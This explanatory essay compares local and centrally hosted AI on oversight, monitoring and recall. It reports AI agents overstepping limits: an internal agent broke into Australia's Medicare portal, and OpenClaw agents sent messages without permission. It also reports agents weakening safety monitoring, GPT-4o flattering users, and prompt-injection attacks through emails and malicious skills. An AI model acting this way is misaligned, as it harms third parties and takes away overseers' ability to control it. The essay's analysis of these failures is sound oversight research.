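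The approval step guards against prompt injection, in which someone takes control of the agent through a message. An email might contain hidden instructions to forward private files or send a scam to everyone in the address book, and the model might follow them. When Buterin tested the system with a scam email, the model refused the first time but on the second attempt only warned him to reconsider. He recommends the same arrangement for cryptocurrency wallets, perhaps exempting payments of up to $100 a day. He reasons that people and models tend to make different mistakes, so requiring both to agree is safer than relying on either alone.

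Buterin warns readers not to copy his tools and assume they are secure, and calls the post a starting point. His local model wrote a game of Snake on the first attempt but could not write a difficult piece of cryptographic code, even after repeated corrections. He then gave the problem to Claude, a hosted model, which solved it immediately. He considers local AI far too weak for many of the tasks he cares about most, including much of his programming, and wants ways to use remote models without revealing who is asking.

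This is one expert's account of his own system, so it shows what is possible but is little evidence of how most people run local models. His controls do more for oversight than for accountability, because they stop the agent from doing certain things, but he does not describe keeping a record of what it does. His operating system helps a little, since it stores the whole configuration in a file and lets him return to an earlier version.

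### Model servers open to the internet

Many other owners have left their models open to strangers. Ollama, a popular program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, an early 2026 survey with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. About 48% advertised tool calling, which can let a model run code or use other software. At least 201 had a standard system prompt that removed safety rules.

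The headline number overstates the problem at any one time, because about 36% of the servers appeared only once. About 23,000 servers kept appearing and generated most of the activity. These are better evidence of neglect, since their owners had plenty of time to notice the problem.

The survey cannot show what share of owners are careless, because a scan finds only the open servers and nobody knows how many closed ones there are. Some owners may also have opened theirs on purpose. About 32% of the servers were on the largest cloud companies' networks, so they were self-managed but not on the owner's own hardware.

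Strangers look for open models they can use for free. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeatedly found that question in the logs of a honeypot, a decoy computer that records attacks. Whoever sent it was checking for a working model. If the model answers, someone else uses it to write spam while the owner pays for the electricity. An owner who read the incoming requests would probably notice this quickly.

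Other scans also found large numbers, though they measured different things. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public services across 15 kinds of software. The security company Intruder examined about a million exposed services, choosing web addresses that began with names such as "ai" and "llm". It reported that many seemed freshly installed and had no login. This selection method favours people who label their servers, so the result does not extend to home users who never named theirs. Intruder and SentinelLABS's parent company sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise bad news, although others can check the basic counts with their own scans.

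### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free agent program that became very popular in January 2026. It runs on the owner's computer, where it can read files, run commands and send messages, but the model behind it may be local or hosted. The evidence about OpenClaw is about how people supervise an agent on their own machine, wherever the model runs. The comparison with Buterin is useful because OpenClaw is built around pi, the agent software he uses inside his sandbox.

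Most owners start with much weaker protection than his. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw typically runs with all the user's privileges, and its main session has no sandbox by default. In theory, a malicious web page could cause the agent to rewrite its own settings and turn off its security features. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default.

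Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 OpenClaw control pages on the public internet on 31 January. Less than a week earlier, there were about 1,000. Most pages required an access token, so a visitor without one could find the page but not use the agent. The count shows how quickly people put the software online, but it is a poor measure of how many agents a stranger could have taken over.

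The security-rating company SecurityScorecard reported more alarming results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* says the company counted 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses and found 63% vulnerable, but linked only 1,493 instances to known vulnerabilities. SecurityScorecard's own *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flags 35.4% of the deployments it observed. These percentages may refer to different dates or definitions of "vulnerable", so none of them is a reliable estimate of how many owners were at risk.

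Estimates of how many add-ons are malicious also vary. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are instructions that teach the agent a new task, often with programs attached. Buterin quotes security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the skills they had seen. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a study that found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2%. It also reports that the company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace. The estimates depend on the sample and the definition of "malicious", but even 2% is a lot for software that can read the owner's passwords.

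For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and the security reports on OpenClaw's GitHub page. They identified 521 weaknesses in the 162 posts and 180 reports that described a specific concern. Problems with access, such as an open control page or an agent with too many permissions, made up 35.3% of these. One owner complained that their agent had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another woke to find that theirs had spent six hours retrying a failed task and used about two million tokens.

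Only 3.5% of the weaknesses concerned monitoring, including missing logs, alerts and approvals. This does not show that most owners kept good logs, because people report problems they notice, and an owner may not notice a missing log until something else goes wrong. The researchers also did not confirm that each reported weakness was real, and people who post about security are not typical users. The sample can show what kinds of failure happen, but not how often.

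There is some evidence that owners and developers are learning from these failures. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 pieces of security advice from the Reddit comments. About 27% concerned limiting what the agent can reach, 14% monitoring and records, and 10% human approval. After someone complained on GitHub that users could not easily see what they were approving, the developers added a screen that shows pending actions. In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious, and that the developers had fixed all those that needed action. But fixes to OpenClaw's code do not help owners who never install them or who give the agent every permission it requests.

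### Models that employers do not know about

Internet scans miss another group, employees who run a model on a work laptop without telling anyone. If an employee uses a hosted chatbot, the company's network can record the connection. A local model needs no connection after the download, so the company may see only one large file arrive. The employee might feed it customer records for months without leaving a trace in the employer's logs.

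Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, argues that many organisations adopt open-weight models for cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks. It is hard to establish how much of this use is unapproved, because surveys of unapproved AI at work may mostly capture hosted chatbots, and a survey about local models would depend on employees admitting to something their employer could not otherwise see. An employee who runs a model without approval may watch it closely, but the organisation that would have to answer for its mistakes cannot oversee a model it does not know exists.

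### Labour and control

Vivek Haldar's essay *The case against local LLMs* offers an explanation for much of this neglect. Haldar enjoys running models at home with Ollama, but argues that people who want to run things themselves think too much about control and too little about labour. Anyone can run an email server, for example, but few people do because someone has to maintain the hardware, change the settings and install security updates. Factories stopped generating their own electricity for similar reasons. Haldar expects most people to choose hosted AI too, because they would rather spend their time on something else.

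The essay is about which kind of AI will become popular, but its argument also applies to oversight. Each power an owner has also creates work. Owners can keep logs and patch the software themselves, but they have to store and read those logs and find out when a patch exists. NewMaxx (2026) describes a serious flaw in Ollama that could leak passwords and other users' conversations. The developers released a fix in February without marking it as a security update, so many owners did not know they needed it.

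However, a hosted service takes over only part of the work. The provider secures and updates the servers, but it does not know whether a particular lesion should have counted as urgent. Someone at the clinic has to compare the model's labels with what doctors later find, wherever the model runs. Haldar's argument is therefore much stronger for maintaining machines and software than for checking whether the answers are good.

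### Deciding what the model may use

An owner also has to decide what information the model should have. Chung and Badhe argue that running a model locally determines where the calculation happens, but not which uses of the data are justified. Their example is an assistant that prepares someone for a meeting. It may need one calendar entry, a folder of documents and a few work emails. If it also searches personal email, it might find a mention of someone's medical leave and include it in a draft to colleagues. The assistant would then have used the information in the wrong place, even though no outside company had seen it.

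An abusive partner who shares a computer with the user may be able to search the assistant's history. Keeping that history on the device protects it from the provider but not from the partner.

Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, used public documentation to score four features from 0 to 3 on five kinds of control. The features were Apple's on-device models, Apple's private cloud service, Google's on-device Gemini Nano, and Microsoft's Recall, which saves searchable pictures of what a user has had on screen. Each scored 1 for limiting which data it uses, meaning it had a broad boundary but no specific limit for each task. None of the documents made clear whether users get adequate notice when a feature calls another program or sends data elsewhere. Chung and Badhe did not test the devices, so the scores reflect only what the companies have documented and could miss other protections.

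This weakens the argument that owners are in control because their data stays local. An owner with an open-weight model can set much tighter limits, as Buterin does with his sandbox. But somebody has to choose those limits for each task and change them when the task changes, which is more labour of the kind Haldar describes.

### Whether large organisations do better

A hospital or a bank can pay people to do all this. It already has staff who manage servers, control access and keep records, and much of the work takes about the same time however many people use the model. Suppose that maintaining a model and checking a sample of its answers takes a technician sixteen hours a week. That is about 29 seconds per letter for a hospital that handles 2,000 referral letters a week, but 24 minutes per letter for a small practice that handles 40, which is probably longer than a doctor would need to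 read the letter and decide without a model.

So scale helps, but there is little evidence that large organisations actually keep watch over their models. Intruder's sample probably includes many organisations, because names such as "ai" in front of a web address are common on business sites, yet many of the services in it had no login. The servers that SentinelLABS found on large cloud networks could belong to organisations or to individuals, who can rent them just as easily. Expert staff can also miss problems, as Anthropic's did for weeks with the faults in Claude in 2025. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found in their own review that their first security check had accepted an update signed with a cancelled key.

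A large organisation may also have a weaker motive to monitor its model. The case for local deployment depends on the owner usually being the first to suffer from the model's mistakes. That is true of Buterin, who could lose his own money and private messages, but at the hospital the patient with the melanoma suffers first. The technicians who run the server do not see the patients, and the doctors may never open the log. A hospital can fix this, but it has to give a particular person the time and authority to compare the model's labels with later diagnoses.

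## What can a central provider see, and who can check what it reports?

When a hospital sends its referral letters to a hosted model, the provider also monitors the model's use, whether or not hospital staff read the log. The provider can't check the labels because it doesn't know which lesions were urgent, but it can search all its customers' requests for people using the model to cause harm. The case for centralised deployment relies on this monitoring, and on outsiders being able to find out how well the provider does it.

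### From a request to a call to the police

Providers keep some details of their monitoring secret so that people cannot easily evade it, but the process generally has six steps:

1. The provider links each request to an account. It usually has an email address for the account, often a phone number or payment card, and the internet address of the connection. If the request comes through another company's app, the provider may know only which company sent it.
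2. Classifiers scan the request and the answer. Some do this before the user sees anything and can block the answer. Others work through stored conversations later, which leaves time for a more careful check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both kinds in describing how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models.
3. Software combines the results. One question about a pesticide means little, but the provider may want to know if the same account has asked forty questions about pesticides, ventilation and a particular office building. It can also notice that fifty new accounts are sending nearly identical requests.
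4. Employees read the conversations that look most serious.
5. The provider can refuse further requests, warn the user or ban the account.
6. In rare cases it tells the police.

The owner of a local model could install the same classifiers, but they would scan only that owner's requests, and an owner who wanted to misuse the model could turn them off. A provider keeps control of its classifiers even when the customer is very large. OpenAI's contract with the US military, for example, confines its models to the cloud, where the company can keep running its own classifiers.

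### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Harmful requests are rare, and this makes them hard to find even with a very accurate classifier. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These round numbers are only an illustration, but the difficulty is general:

harmful conversations flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

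harmless conversations flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of alerts that are real = 95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

The classifier labels 99.9% of conversations correctly, but more than 99% of its alerts are about people who have done nothing wrong. If an employee needs three minutes to read each alert, the provider needs about 63 people reading eight hours a day to find the 95 real cases.

A second classifier can reduce this work. If it also flags 95% of the harmful conversations the first one caught and 1% of the false alarms, employees have to read only about 190 conversations a day, of which 90 are harmful. But the provider then misses ten harmful conversations a day instead of five. The second classifier also has to make different mistakes from the first, and both might well flag a murder scene from a novel.

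The provider can also count alerts by account, which is where seeing everyone's requests helps most. Suppose each account has 20 conversations a day and employees look only at accounts with three or more alerts. If false alarms fall at random, only about one innocent account in the 500,000 will reach three every two days. The provider will almost certainly catch all five people if five people have all 100 harmful conversations, but it will catch almost none if the conversations come from 100 different accounts. In practice, false alarms also tend to recur on the same accounts, because the novelist will probably write another murder scene the next day.

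An owner has less trouble with false alarms. The same classifier would wrongly flag about two of the 2,000 letters a hospital handles in a week, and someone could easily read both. But the hospital would not learn that another hospital had received the same fraudulent letter.

### Published cases of misuse

The companies' own reports show that monitoring catches people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes cases of romance scams and other frauds, and four covert influence operations, in which people hide who is behind a political message. OpenAI links one of the four to what it calls China's "cyber special operations". An earlier report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes an organised scam network that appeared to be in Cambodia and an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after OpenAI acted against it.

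Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported a more alarming kind of case in October 2026, writing that the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons". He referred readers to a threat report from a few weeks earlier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the full statement. Amodei was defending Anthropic's safety record against a critic, and the word "potential" leaves open how many of the people involved meant to build a weapon or could have built one.

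These reports are good evidence that a provider can see things that would be invisible if everyone ran their own model, but not of how much the provider misses. The companies choose which cases to publish, and a list of successes doesn't show how many cases went undetected.

Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, according to a security blogger's guide to the company's August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for that period. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it, which is evidence of the company's honesty, but the case also gives reason to doubt that a provider knows how well its own monitoring works.

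### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known failure happened after the classifiers had flagged the user's account. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) adds that the company's systems for detecting misuse, including possible violence, had flagged the account.

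About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Fortune (2026). They decided against it. OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer activity to them only if it indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Seek Your Sounds), and the company judged that this activity did not.

OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account and decided not to refer it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) have confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The central facts are therefore not in doubt, but the description of the internal debate depends on the Journal's sources.

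OpenAI was also slow to tell the provincial government. It had an already scheduled meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting, and the province says the company did not mention the account. A day later, OpenAI asked the officials for a contact at the RCMP.

Two weeks after that, OpenAI revealed that the attacker had evaded the ban by opening a second account. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company found it only after the police had published her name. The first step in the process had therefore failed as well as the last, because a ban applies to an account and the provider has to recognise the person when they come back.

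OpenAI said in February that under its revised rules it would refer the original account to the police. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient" and has argued for a national threshold at which AI companies must report a user.

To judge whether OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was too high, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts it had banned without a referral, and what those people went on to do. OpenAI's reason for limiting referrals is that a police visit can distress the account holder, and the false-alarm calculation partly supports this concern. Still, a dozen people had read enough to be worried. If the attacker had used a model on her own laptop, nobody at OpenAI could have decided whether to call the police.

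### Deleted conversations and divided work

A provider can also agree not to keep the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some business customers zero data retention, which means the company does not store their requests or the model's answers after it responds. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The provider can still run a classifier while handling each request, but it cannot review the text later. If it learns in October that a certain phrase indicates fraud, it cannot search September's conversations for that phrase. An investigator cannot search them either, because even a court order for chat logs cannot recover text that the provider never stored.

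The customer then has the only copy, if there is one. A hospital with zero data retention therefore has records only as good as its own logging, much like a hospital that runs its own model. It also has the disadvantage that it cannot keep the weights.

People can also divide their work between services. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who used several AI models. The Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with another company's model. OpenAI repeats the point in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) and notes that one Chinese influence operator used different models at different stages.

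A romance scammer might write a dating profile with one company's chatbot, translate the messages with another's, and make the photographs on a home computer. The first company sees a request for help with a dating profile, which is hardly suspicious, and the second sees some affectionate messages. Neither can combine the warning signs as a single provider of all three services could. The companies could share what they know, and OpenAI says it publishes its reports partly for that purpose, but a report published months later does little to stop a scam already under way.

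Resellers cause a similar problem. The shadow services that Zhang and colleagues studied can send many people's requests through a few accounts. A provider that bans one of these accounts may cut off hundreds of users without learning which of them was planning a fraud.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare breach

Providers also use their own models, often before release, when no outside customer is there to notice a problem. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

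In one of these cases, an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach a chatbot outside the company. According to OpenAI's account, linked in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The detection was fast, but an agent that works much faster than a person can do a lot in two and a half hours.

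It took OpenAI far longer to notice what one of its agents had done in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieves public and non-public data |
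| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness in its portal is real |
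| 19 September | By now, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know |

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. The harm may therefore have been small, but Australia did not know about the break-in for 83 days, and OpenAI knew for at least 29 of them.

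The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also complained to Altman directly and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth reports that the agent might have compromised three other government systems (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

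This case supports both sides of the argument. OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing its records of an enormous number of runs. A careless person running an agent at home would probably have kept no such records and might never have known about the break-in. But the agency had not detected the intrusion, so until September only OpenAI, the party responsible, could report it.

The documents are also one-sided. They became public because an Australian senator asked the government for them, and they show almost hour by hour what officials did after the email arrived. The public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the twelve weeks before that.

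Monitoring records are useful only if the monitoring works. In October, OpenAI reported two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that outside testers found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring system the same month.

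### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, which ran that test, is an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It has also reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it, and relied partly on its own tests of the model instead. Anthropic had cited a small survey about how its models were being used. METR looked closely and found that the company's summary had counted a missing response to one question as a "no", a small mistake that matters in a survey of that size.

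In the August report, which covered newer models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that section. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

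Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, and some of the examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the provider's monitoring, which the case for centralised deployment depends on.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report and did not examine Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but did neither. METR says it changed only minor wording and points of method, and none of its conclusions. Even so, a veto limits what readers can learn from reviews in general, because they see only the ones the company allows.

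Anthropic had by then agreed to better terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says the team has six members, who have company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

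On 5 November, METR published the results of a longer investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speed-up matters because models could improve faster than anyone can test them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

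Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that figure. Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help rival developers move faster, which is a serious reason to withhold them. METR was allowed to say that redactions had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

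The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

The investigation did reveal that Anthropic's public August report was more definite about how much AI was speeding up its research than the company was in private. The public version said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence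 was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could know that they differed in certainty.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

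Redaction on this scale can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside their own companies. METR states that none of the companies held back information important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. Evidence about safeguards may be easier to publish than evidence about how to do research faster.

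### Judging the evaluators

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published six weeks before the redacted report, Ajeya Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own opinions. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. If investigators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and a company could choose friendly evaluators. She also thinks companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

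Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had proposed in September that every leading AI company admit outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has over it.

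The objection about staff has some force, since two and a half people cannot read much of what a company like Anthropic produces. Money may be less of an obstacle now, because METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The objection about friendship is harder to assess. METR has published several findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, including the miscounted survey response, but nobody can know what a less friendly evaluator would have found.

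The strongest objection is that METR lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor. A bank cannot turn away supervisors whose questions it dislikes, but METR's access to Anthropic depends on Anthropic's continued agreement, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is voluntary.

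### One company or millions of owners

Supporters of centralised AI can reply, with good reason, that a large company is still much easier to question than millions of owners. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, seven people from OpenAI answered questions from Canadian cabinet members in Ottawa. Albanese knew whom to complain to about Medicare. If the agent had been running on one of the open Ollama servers that SentinelLABS found, officials would first have had to find the owner, who might not have known what the agent had done.

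But a company can answer questions without letting anyone check the answers. The ministers called their meeting with OpenAI "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. They could ask why nobody had told the police, but OpenAI held the conversations, reviewers' notes and records of similar cases that they would need to check the answer.

The reply holds only if outsiders have access that the company cannot withdraw when the questions become awkward. Someone other than the company would have to settle disputes over redactions, perhaps a regulator who could read the disputed passages in private. After an incident, investigators would need the original logs and the internal messages about them to establish when the company learned of it. METR published a proposal in July on the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it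 might require. The people affected would also need to hear quickly from a named contact, rather than through a public tip inbox.

Giving outsiders this much access to a company's secrets creates another way for those secrets to leak. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers methodically probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a group with employee-like access to several AI companies is an obvious target.

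Outsiders would also have to test the monitoring itself. In the earlier example, only 5 of the almost 10 million conversations that the classifier does not flag are harmful, so an inspector sampling them at random would have to read about 2 million to find one. It would be far easier for inspectors to send their own harmful test conversations through ordinary accounts. If they send 200, a classifier that catches 95% should flag about 190. If it flags only 170, the company's figure is almost certainly wrong for conversations of that kind. Regular tests like this might have exposed the gap that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months.

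They would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, where the classifier worked and the employees disagreed about what to do. To check such decisions, an outsider would have to read a sample of the cases the company chose not to refer to the police and have the power to ask why.

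## Can a faulty model be corrected or withdrawn?

Advocates of centralised deployment argue that a provider can correct a model for everyone or withdraw it, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In 2025, OpenAI released one model that it hosted itself and one whose weights people could download.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of its GPT-4o model, and it finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

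OpenAI watched how people used the model over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and users did not have to install anything.

The fault came from OpenAI's training process, in which a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

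OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well in automated tests, but none of them measured flattery. In a small trial, users also liked the new version. Much the same kind of user approval had probably helped to cause the fault, so a flattering model was likely to pass this trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later described this as "the wrong call". It has since added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over such behaviour.

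Most of this account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check what the testers wrote. But the company had little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own experts. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with identifying the fault, whereas OpenAI mentions its own monitoring and user feedback.

### Models that nobody can recall

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that a determined attacker could fine-tune the model to cause harm, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues contrast this release with the GPT-4o update. When they wrote, gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That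 figure overstates the number of users because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, but OpenAI could not recall the copies even if there were only a few thousand.

Deleting a model from the website that hosts it has a limited effect. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from its page on Hugging Face without publicly explaining why. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until someone changed the address. Copies on people's own computers kept working, and other users posted the same weights elsewhere on Hugging Face.

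A deletion would matter more for a very large model. Few people own enough hardware to run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion weights, so most of its users depend on a hosting company that could stop offering it. Casper and colleagues agree that ending a service can make a model much harder to get. Only people with money and expertise could still run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the danger of misuse from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among these people.

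### How a fix reaches the user

A fix can be a new set of weights, a changed system prompt, or a correction to the software around the model. How it reaches the user depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What has to happen | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | The provider changes the model on its servers | A customer may be using a pinned version |
| Vendor-managed model on a phone, PC or car | The vendor sends an update and the device installs it | The device is offline or too old, or its owner keeps postponing the update |
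| Open weights on the owner's machine | The developer publishes a new version; the owner hears about it, downloads it and tests it | The owner never hears about it or prefers the old version |
| Open weights on rented cloud servers | The customer does the same work on the rented machine | The same; the cloud company does not normally replace a customer's model |
| Provider's closed model in an air-gapped network | The provider prepares a new version, and the customer approves it and brings it in | Security checks take time, and the provider may not know whether the customer has installed it |

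Correcting a model takes more work for owners who have fine-tuned it. Suppose a hospital trained an open-weight model on its own referral letters, and the developer later corrects a fault in the original. The hospital has to fine-tune the corrected version and test it again. If the hospital shared its version with three clinics, those clinics depend on the hospital to do this. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the original developer may not know which modified versions exist. Even if it did, their users would have to choose to adopt its fix, as Tse and colleagues note.

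However, an owner can make some corrections faster than a provider would. An owner who finds that a model flatters people can add a line to the system prompt, much as OpenAI did that Sunday night. The skin clinic whose model overlooked a mention of bleeding near the end of a letter could fine-tune the model on such letters the same week. A provider with hundreds of millions of users might never fix a fault that affects one clinic.

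### Thirty per cent after 90 days

Suppose a developer publishes a corrected open-weight model. To illustrate how slowly the correction might spread, assume that 20% of owners never update and that, among the other 80%, half of those still using the old model update in each 30-day period. These numbers are invented.

share still using the faulty version after t days = 20% + 80% × (1/2)^(t/30)

after 30 days = 20% + 40% = 60%

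after 90 days = 20% + 10% = 30%

after 180 days = 20% + 1.25% ≈ 21%

If reminders cut the half-life to 10 days, about 20% of users would still have the faulty version after 90 days. Almost all of them would be people who were never going to update, so the developer would have to reach them to lower the share further. A central provider that replaced the model as quickly as OpenAI replaced GPT-4o would have finished on the first day.

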